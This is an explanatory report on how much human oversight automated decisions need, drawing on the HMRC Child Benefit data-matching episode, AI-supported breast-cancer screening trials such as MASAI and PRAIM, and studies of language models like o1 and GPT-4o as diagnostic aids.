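# AI in medical diagnosis and experiment design, and when automated decisions about people need human oversight

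## What human oversight of an automated decision means

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people check, correct or stop an automated system, before or after it acts. It is needed wherever software takes over part of a judgement that a doctor, a scientist or an official used to make alone. In public debate, people usually count medical diagnosis and experiment design among the clear benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), and decisions on welfare, bail and insurance among the things a machine should not settle by itself. Three cases help to test this division. The questions for each are who suffers from an error, who would notice it, and whether anyone can undo it.

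In a breast-screening clinic, a model scans a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and marks a patch of tissue as suspicious. A radiologist looks at the image and the woman's history and decides whether to call her back. If the mark is wrong and the radiologist calls her back, she has a further test and some anxious days of waiting, and the test reveals the mistake. If the model and the radiologist both miss a real tumour, nobody notices until symptoms appear or she has her next screening, and she cannot get back the months of treatment she has lost.

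In a chemistry laboratory, a model picks the next mixture for a robot to prepare and measure. Most bad picks waste some reagents and an afternoon. The measurement reveals the error, and the model uses the result to make its next pick. But some mixtures could explode or give off toxic gas, and a chemist has to rule those out before the robot starts. The model may also never pick a mixture that would have worked, which is a loss, though not to any identifiable person.

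In the third case, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched its Child Benefit records against Home Office airline data to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A pilot in 2024 prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments. When HMRC began the rollout in August 2025, it dropped an early check against payroll tax records, and by October it had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reviewed the episode, and its *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* puts the number of eligible claimants who lost their payments without warning at over 8,000. These families could easily notice the error because their money stopped. HMRC could restore the payments, but that does not undo the weeks without income. By April 2026 it had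 paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. The opposite error, continuing to pay a family that has left the country, costs each taxpayer a little and gives nobody a reason to complain. HMRC calculated that the rollout saved £60 million.

It matters little to a family that has lost its benefit whether the decision came from a neural network or a much simpler match between two databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, likewise covers both fixed-rule systems and those that use AI in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

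### From decision support to automated decision

The mammogram model produces decision support, which is output for a person to consider before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without a person first weighing the individual case. Examples are a benefit suspension that follows directly from a data match and the robot's choice of its next experiment.

Many arrangements lie between a machine that offers advice and one that acts alone. The standard way to describe them comes from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of work a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each type can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing and acting, the paper uses a ten-step scale, which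 runs roughly as follows.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
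| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person |

A system can be highly automated in one type of work and not in another, so "how automated is it?" rarely has a single answer. In the screening clinic, the machine does much of the analysis but none of the acting, and the radiologist still decides whether to recall the patient. In the laboratory, software and robots may do all four types of work at a high level. In the HMRC case, the gathering and analysis were a data match, and what mattered most to families was how little happened between the match and the stopped payment.

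*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the scale. At level 5, nothing happens until the person approves it. At level 6, the process runs without approval, though the person can still redirect it. This matters in practice when the reviewer is ill, overloaded or looking at something else, because cases then pile up at level 5 but are decided without anyone looking at them at level 6.

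American medicine has its own version of the scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the code set that US doctors use to report their services for payment, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software for this purpose into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves all the interpretation to the doctor. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, without drawing an independent conclusion from it. Autonomous software interprets and concludes, and the AMA divides it further:

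- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II it announces an action and leaves the doctor a reasonable chance to stop it.
- At Level III it starts the action, which continues unless a doctor intervenes.

Level II corresponds to level 6 on the engineering scale, and Level III to about level 7. The AMA classifies Level I as "autonomous", but a doctor still has to make the decision, so in this report's terms it is decision support. Anyone who reads that a medical product is autonomous should therefore check which level is meant. The AMA revised these definitions in May 2026, after applicants and reviewers had asked for clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes classified in this way, up from one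 in 2021.

All of these scales describe the arrangement on paper. In practice, a radiologist or benefits officer may approve whatever the system recommends because of workload or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on those recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to supervise it accordingly. This fits the definition of an automated decision given above, which depends on whether a person weighed the case, something a signature alone does not prove.

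### Forms of human review

Under prior review, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a manager signs off an expense claim before the accounts department pays it. One reviewer may not be enough for the most serious decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for more than one person to independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and gives the withdrawal of funds as an example.

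In review by exception, a person sees only the cases that the system defers, meaning those it hands over instead of deciding. A supermarket self-checkout, for example, totals the groceries unaided but calls an attendant to check the age of someone buying wine. In welfare, the EDPS suggests deferral for claims where the income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that deferral will happen automatically. Many systems are poor at detecting when a case is beyond their capabilities, and even one that registers high uncertainty will still decide the case unless its designers have built in a way to hand it over.

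In after-the-fact review, a person checks all or a sample of decisions once they have taken effect, as when a tax office accepts most returns as filed and audits a few later. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, reviewers would have checked about 2,400 of the 23,794 Child Benefit suspensions. If the roughly 8,000 wrongful suspensions were spread evenly, the sample would have included about 800 of them, more than enough to reveal a serious problem. The review would not have directly helped the other 7,200 families. Baum and Laux say that periodic review mostly corrects how the system behaves in future and comes too late for decisions already made. They add that elapsed time does not determine whether a review is after the fact. If an office holds a week's decisions until someone has checked them, the check still comes before anyone is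 affected.

An appeal begins with the person affected, such as a driver who contests a parking fine issued by a camera system. Appeals cost the organisation little when errors are rare, but they rely on contestability, the affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. A family whose benefit has stopped knows that something has happened, but a woman whose mammogram came back clear has no reason to appeal, even if the model and the radiologist both missed a tumour. Appeals therefore reveal only the mistakes that people can see and resent. This may explain another item on the EDPS checklist, that samples should include both positive and negative outcomes.

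Much of the literature instead describes a person as "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person in the loop as approving each decision, a person on the loop as stepping in on exceptions, and a person over the loop as setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. According to the same work, approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and it declines into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Stepping in on exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall performance can handle large numbers of decisions but detects harm to individuals late. The work recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

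HMRC's process, relaunched in March 2026, shows that the timing of a challenge can matter as much as the right to make one. Claimants now have a month to prove that they are eligible before HMRC suspends the payment. This is similar to the veto window at level 6, although claimants have to supply the proof themselves.

### Two kinds of error and the cut-off between them

A model that sorts people into two groups can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a flag on someone who does not have the condition; a false negative is a failure to flag someone who does. Two measures describe how often a test gets each group right:

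- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).

Most models give a score rather than a plain yes or no, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 100 of them have cancer, and a model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The figures below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

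| Cut-off | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 60% | 99% |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 80% | 95% |
| 30 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 90% | 90% |

In this example, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 finds 20 more cancers but adds 396 false alarms, about 20 for each extra cancer found. Lowering it again, from 50 to 30, finds 10 more cancers but adds 495 false alarms, about 50 for each. No cut-off eliminates both missed cancers and false alarms, because moving it reduces one and increases the other.

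Even at a cut-off of 50, where the model clears 95% of healthy women, only 80 of the 575 women it flags (about 14%) have cancer. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a search for a few ineligible claimants among many honest ones.

Reducing both errors at once requires a better model or more information. HMRC's payroll check provided such information. Removing it led to many more wrongful suspensions, and HMRC later restored it.

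One common way to arrange deferral is to give the system two cut-offs. Suppose the clinic lets the model clear every woman who scores 30 or below, recalls every woman above 70, and sends the scores in between to a radiologist. The radiologist then reads 921 mammograms instead of 10,000, including those of 30 of the 100 women with cancer. But nobody looks at the images of the 8,920 women the model clears, 10 of whom have cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed cancer does, what the radiologist's time could achieve elsewhere, and how many of the 10 a radiologist would have caught. The model's scores don't measure any of these things. Whoever sets the two cut-offs controls thousands of decisions in advance, and Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of human involvement in its own right, provided that people can revise them in light of the results.

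### How much review a decision should keep

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote for designers deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their main test was the effect on the human operator because, they argued, automation changes people's work as well as replacing it. The machine's reliability and the harm from a bad outcome came second. That order is reasonable for a control room, but it fits less well when the person harmed by an error is not the operator, as with a patient or a parent on Child Benefit. In those cases there is a strong case for considering the harm first.

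Diagnosis makes it hard to sort uses of AI simply into those that are safe and those that need oversight, because it is both among the most celebrated uses and a high-stakes decision about a person. Its errors can be both invisible and permanent. The EDPS lists medical diagnoses alongside benefit assessments, recruitment and credit approvals as consequential decisions that organisations increasingly automate. On the three questions asked of the opening cases, a missed tumour is worse than a wrongly stopped payment, because the harm can be greater, the victim is less likely to notice, and less of it can be put right. Diagnosis may have the better reputation partly because a doctor has usually kept the final say, in which case the reputation is due as much to the doctor's oversight as to the software.

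Subject matter alone, then, is a poor guide to which decisions need human review. Every automated decision has, at least in principle, an oversight threshold, the point at which its consequences and risk of error call for a given degree of human review. The question is which features of a decision should set that threshold, and so how much human review it should keep.

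## Image-reading AI in cancer screening

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors read images is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials in both. Breast screening is also useful for studying how much human review a decision needs, since most European programmes already use a lot of it. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and doubtful cases go to a meeting of colleagues. Software could replace one of those readings, or both for some women.

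### From labelled scans to a risk score

A screening model learns from old mammograms whose outcomes are known. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the training of Vara MG, a German commercial system. Its makers used more than 2 million images, labelled normal, benign or malignant based on radiologists' reports and biopsies. A clear result at the woman's next screening confirmed a "normal" label. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 of the images.

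The model is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes many small filters across an image. The first filters respond to simple features such as edges and bright specks. Later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a dense mass with a spiky border, and the last stage produces a number. That number is useless until the model is trained. Training compares it with the image's label, adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. The model learns what cancer looks like from the labels, not from written rules, so its accuracy is limited by theirs.

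For a new patient, Vara MG scores each of the four images (two views of each breast) and combines these scores with those of her earlier mammograms, if any, into one figure between 0 and 1. The company used two models, one tuned for high sensitivity and one for high specificity, and set their cut-offs on separate past scans so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged "normal" and 1.5% would trigger an alert. The rest get no label.

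### The MASAI trial

The main randomised evidence comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Its software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the software highlighted suspicious areas for them. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

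At least one radiologist therefore read every scan in MASAI, however low its score. The software's findings were decision support, but the software also determined, without anyone considering the individual case, whether a second radiologist would read the scan.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements, and they left 19 out of the analysis. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are tumours that a radiologist overlooked, some were hidden by dense tissue, and some grew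 quickly after a scan that was correctly read as clear.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The last row, from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, is the source of the widely reported 44% cut in workload. That cut is in the number of readings, not in hours.

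In the sensitivity calculation, interval cancers count as the missed cases. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Per 10,000 women, the sum is:

- with AI, 64 ÷ (64 + 15.5) = 80.5%;
- without AI, 50 ÷ (50 + 17.6) = 74.0%, slightly off the published 73.8% because the detection rates are rounded.

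Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first number in each sum, the cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 2. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Chance aside, about 12 of the 14 extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years without AI. They would have appeared at a later screening, or never.

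### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" overstates the result

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers use such trials when the new method has another advantage, in this case less reading for radiologists. The margin was 20%, which would allow up to 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women, based on the comparison group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000.

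The 12% figure comes from the ratio of the two rates, which was 0.88. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the fall as an established fact, and Live Science called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not prove a fall. AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

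With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a gap of 11 women. The published p-value of 0.41 means that if AI made no difference, about 41% of such trials would still produce a gap at least this large. The European position paper therefore calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer of the more worrying interval cancers in the AI group. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, and 38 of stage T2 or above (in practice, larger than 2 cm) with AI and 48 without. These differences are encouraging, but they rest on small numbers and the researchers present them as descriptive. The rise in sensitivity has better support (p = 0.031). It held for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, in which abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. Allegretto,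 in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without.

### What MASAI leaves open

The trial cannot show whether fewer women die. Kristina Lång, its senior author, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality. But that rate may not have changed in the trial, so it provides little evidence about deaths.

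It also cannot rule out overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European position paper's panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since some small invasive tumours grow too slowly to matter. The next screening round will be more informative. If AI merely found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time. If they don't, some of the extra diagnoses were probably unnecessary. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round, as well as the costs.

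The MASAI result also comes from one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both. So even a routine upgrade changes which women get a second reader, probably for the better in this case, but a programme would have to check.

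MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists in an organised Swedish programme. In countries where only one radiologist reads each scan, there is no second reading to eliminate, and radiologists may respond differently to the software's marks. The design also cannot separate the effect of those marks from the effect of the triage.

### PRAIM and the newer trials

PRAIM, the German study that Eisemann and colleagues describe, is much larger but not randomised. It followed screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists and 463,094 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one reader using Vara MG. Those readers saw the "normal" tags in their list of cases. For the most suspicious scans, the software showed an alert and the location of the suspicious area only after the radiologist had judged the scan to be clear. This order protects the radiologist's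 first judgement from automation bias. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer.

Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while the recall rate barely changed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are adjusted because radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" cases in it and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, which left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan for this reason. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical correction. They tested the new method in simulations and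 with a dummy intervention, which showed almost no effect, as expected. The correction looks sound, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which sells the software.

PRAIM raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was in-situ cancer of the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000, and its confidence interval included zero.

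Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that AI raised detection by 22% across five non-randomised studies, with a fairly narrow range of uncertainty. Across three randomised or paired trials, the estimated increase was 13%, and the range included no effect. They note that confounding would produce this pattern, and they rely mainly on the randomised evidence. Their review covers literature up to the end of 2025, so it does not include MASAI's interval cancer results.

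A Swedish trial that reported results in 2026 used AI to add an examination rather than remove a reading. In ScreenTrustMRI, the software scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared, to find women who might have a hidden cancer. It rated 4,555 of 59,810 women as high risk, and 1,315 of them were randomised into two groups, one of which was offered an MRI scan. Over 27 months, late detection was 5 per 1,000 women in the group offered MRI and 26 per 1,000 in the other group, according to UA.News' *Sweden*. Late detection included interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 3 women against 17, so the effect is large but the numbers are small. The software is still a research tool and is not authorised for clinical use.

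### Letting AI clear the lowest-risk scans

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, and radiologists are in short supply, so some researchers propose that software should clear the lowest-scoring scans without a human reader. This would turn decision support into an automated decision, as already happens in some retinal screening. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, used 2,652 examinations to estimate how many cancers would go unread. One cut-off reduced the reading workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers radiologists would have had a chance to find. A lower cut-off reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of those cancers.

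Studies of newer software on larger data sets found better odds for AI-only clearance. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Vara on 18 years of Norwegian scans and counted the cancers that radiologists had found but AI-only clearance would have missed. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for 114,229 scans at one US centre, using the open-source model Mirai. The table converts the counts from both papers and from PRAIM into missed cancers per 10,000 women screened.

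| Data | Share of scans cleared by AI alone | Cancers lost that radiologists found, per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (Hovda and colleagues) | 50% | 0.2 |
| Norway | 70% | 1.1 |
| Norway | 80% | 2.0 |
| Norway | 90% | 4.2 |
| Germany (Eisemann and colleagues) | 57% | 1.0 |
| United States (Bernstein and colleagues) | 36% | 2.6 |
| United States | 75% | 12.3 |

At a similar share of cleared scans, the US figure is more than ten times the Norwegian one. Part of the gap may come from the models, since Mirai estimates a woman's risk over the coming year and used only two-dimensional images, while the US radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones as well. Whatever the cause, a finding that AI can safely clear 70% of scans applies only to the model, cut-off and clinic studied.

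The missed cancers also have to be weighed against possible gains. In the US data, radiologists had recalled 5,803 women without cancer whose scans the model would have cleared at the 75% level, so for each extra cancer missed, about 41 women would have avoided a false alarm. Radiologists with fewer and riskier scans to read might also find tumours they would otherwise have missed. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists caught 30% of those tumours, the number of extra missed cancers would fall to zero at the 36% level, but only from 141 to 121 at the 75% level. They use 30% as an illustration and say the true figure is unknown. For PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

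Spanish researchers have since tested AI-only clearance prospectively, in a study of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the software cleared low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more women recalled for each additional cancer, whereas the German data had predicted a fall. The net gain in detection is good evidence for the strategy as a whole, but it does not show that the unread scans were free of cancer, because better reading of the other scans can more than offset cancers missed in the cleared ones.

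The hardest objection to answer is that the software's work is difficult to check, because missed cancers stay hidden for so long. Reviewing a sample of cleared scans afterwards would also reveal far less than in the Child Benefit case. At the 70% level in Norway, the software would have cleared about 712,000 scans, including 107 with a cancer that radiologists found. Checking 10% of them would have meant reading about 71,000 scans to find about 11 cancers over 18 years. At that rate, a gradual decline in the software's performance could easily go unnoticed. Software also changes during use, as in PRAIM, where the company updated the models three times during the study.

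Missing some of these cancers would also be hard to defend to the women concerned. In 12 of the 107 Norwegian cases, both radiologists had independently rated the scan as at least moderately suspicious. A programme may accept one more missed cancer per 10,000 in exchange for radiologists' time, but a patient whose tumour two doctors would have seen has a different complaint from a patient whose tumour was undetectable. According to DenseBreast-info, an information site on breast density and screening, a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

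The time saved is smaller than the share of scans suggests, because easy scans are quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Scans tagged normal made up 59% of their scans but only about 46% of their reading time. Keeping one human reader for these scans, as MASAI did, saves less time but leaves a chance of catching cancers the software misses.

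That chance depends on how carefully the reader looks. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and in 2.3 of every 10,000 in the group without AI. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomised, so the difference may be due to chance or to other differences between the groups. It would also fit with the tag making radiologists look less closely, in which case the German figure in the table above is too low.

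For now, the largest planned test keeps one human reader. The UK's health service has begun inviting women to a trial that aims to include nearly 700,000 over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI support can read most scans instead of two specialists. Peter Johnson, NHS England's national clinical director for cancer, has promised that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

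## Language models as diagnostic aids

Researchers have been testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the kind of diagnosis doctors do in an emergency department. A doctor there starts with a complaint such as breathlessness and has to work out which of many illnesses could explain it. This is a broader task than screening, where software answers one question about one kind of image. The models now do very well on written cases, but there is much less evidence that patients benefit from their use.

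### From a written case to a ranked list

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. For a diagnosis, a user describes the case and asks for a list of explanations, ranked from most to least likely. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the list is complete. If the notes describe joint pain and a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks, "lupus" becomes a probable next word because medical texts often mention it with those symptoms. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out lengthy reasoning before they answer.

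A language model generates the order of its list of diagnoses as text, like the rest of its answer. The list has no equivalent of the cut-off that a clinic can adjust on a mammogram model's scores. The closest a clinic can come is to change the wording of the instructions or the number of diagnoses the model may name, since a longer list is more likely to include the right one.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 published teaching cases. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, but the first entry was right only 52% of the time. In one case, the patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. The older GPT-4 listed nine possibilities, all wrong. o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularaemia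 second and the correct infection third, and it got full marks because the graders checked only whether the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list.

Written cases are also less uniform than mammograms. They contain only what someone asked about, noticed and wrote down, and the model cannot examine the patient to fill the gaps. The output varies too, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The researchers asked o1-preview 100 times to estimate, before any test, how likely it was that a patient in a short case had a urinary tract infection. The middle half of its answers ran from 10% to 20%, while the reference range from the medical literature was 0% to 1%.

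After a positive test, the model's typical answer rose to 90%, while the highest value in the reference range was 8.3%. Such errors are hard to catch because a bad estimate reads as smoothly as a good one. Human review might not have helped, because reviewers are unlikely to correct a mistake they share, and the typical answer from 553 doctors and other clinicians was 80%.

### o1 on emergency patients' records

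The final version of the study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* without "superhuman" in the title. Its most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers picked these patients at random from those the hospital later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care.

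For each patient, the researchers extracted the text on file at three points in time. The o1 model and two experienced hospital physicians read the same text and each listed up to five diagnoses. Software put the lists into one format, and two other physicians graded them without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, the graders answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time. The table shows how often the model's and each physician's lists contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

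| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's advantage over the physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It was right about 51 patients, and the better physician was right about 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

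This is strong evidence that o1 can read a chart well, since the records were real and the graders were blinded. But diagnosis normally also draws on what a doctor sees and hears at the bedside, such as the patient's colour and how hard they are breathing, which the physicians in the study could not observe.

Other clinicians had also largely written the chart. According to Brodeur and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the triage record already included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later text included the treating doctors' reasoning. Some of the rise from 67% to 82% therefore reflects what the hospital's staff had worked out by then. The experiment does not show how well o1 would diagnose patients if it had to gather the facts itself.

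Every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted, so the results resemble a measure of sensitivity, without a comparable measure of specificity. We can learn little from them about the people an emergency department sends home, among whom a missed heart attack would be disastrous and false alarms would be common. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency doctors spend more effort deciding who needs treatment first and who needs to be admitted than identifying the exact disease.

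The claim in the paper's abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is a little too strong. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using their usual resources. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, its lead over physicians was not statistically significant. It also did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must rule out first. Catching these arguably matters more than average accuracy.

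Peter Brodeur, the study's co-first author, told eWeek that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*). In one case of suspected Crohn's disease in the preprint, for example, the hospital's first diagnostic test was a single CT scan of the bowel, while the o1-preview model proposed about 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy.

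OpenAI has since replaced o1 with o3 and several later generations, and newer models would probably score higher on the same records. Those scores would still depend on charts that people wrote about patients already known to be seriously ill.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients, often without a senior doctor to consult. Since early 2025, some officers have used AI Consult, a tool built into the clinics' electronic records.

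When an officer finishes one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and clicks elsewhere, the system sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
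- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

The officer can then keep or change the decision. In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription. AI Consult is therefore decision support. Like the alerts in the German screening study, it appears only after a person has made a first judgement.

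Timing mattered a great deal. Officers had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models so that the advice would arrive before the officer made a decision.

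The clinics also had to decide what should trigger a red alert, much as a screening programme sets a cut-off, and they did this through written instructions to the model. The instructions include sample cases, such as a visit with no vital signs recorded, which should always be red. Early versions produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the instructions before officers learned to ignore the alerts.

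The 2025 study reported covering 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with AI Consult, or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

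Much of the benefit depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached officers individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the model ran without showing officers its alerts.

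Even when the model's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits. Some of these may not be real errors, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. The physicians saw only the written record, so an officer who recorded the same care more fully could have looked like a better clinician. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and chose the physicians who did the rating.

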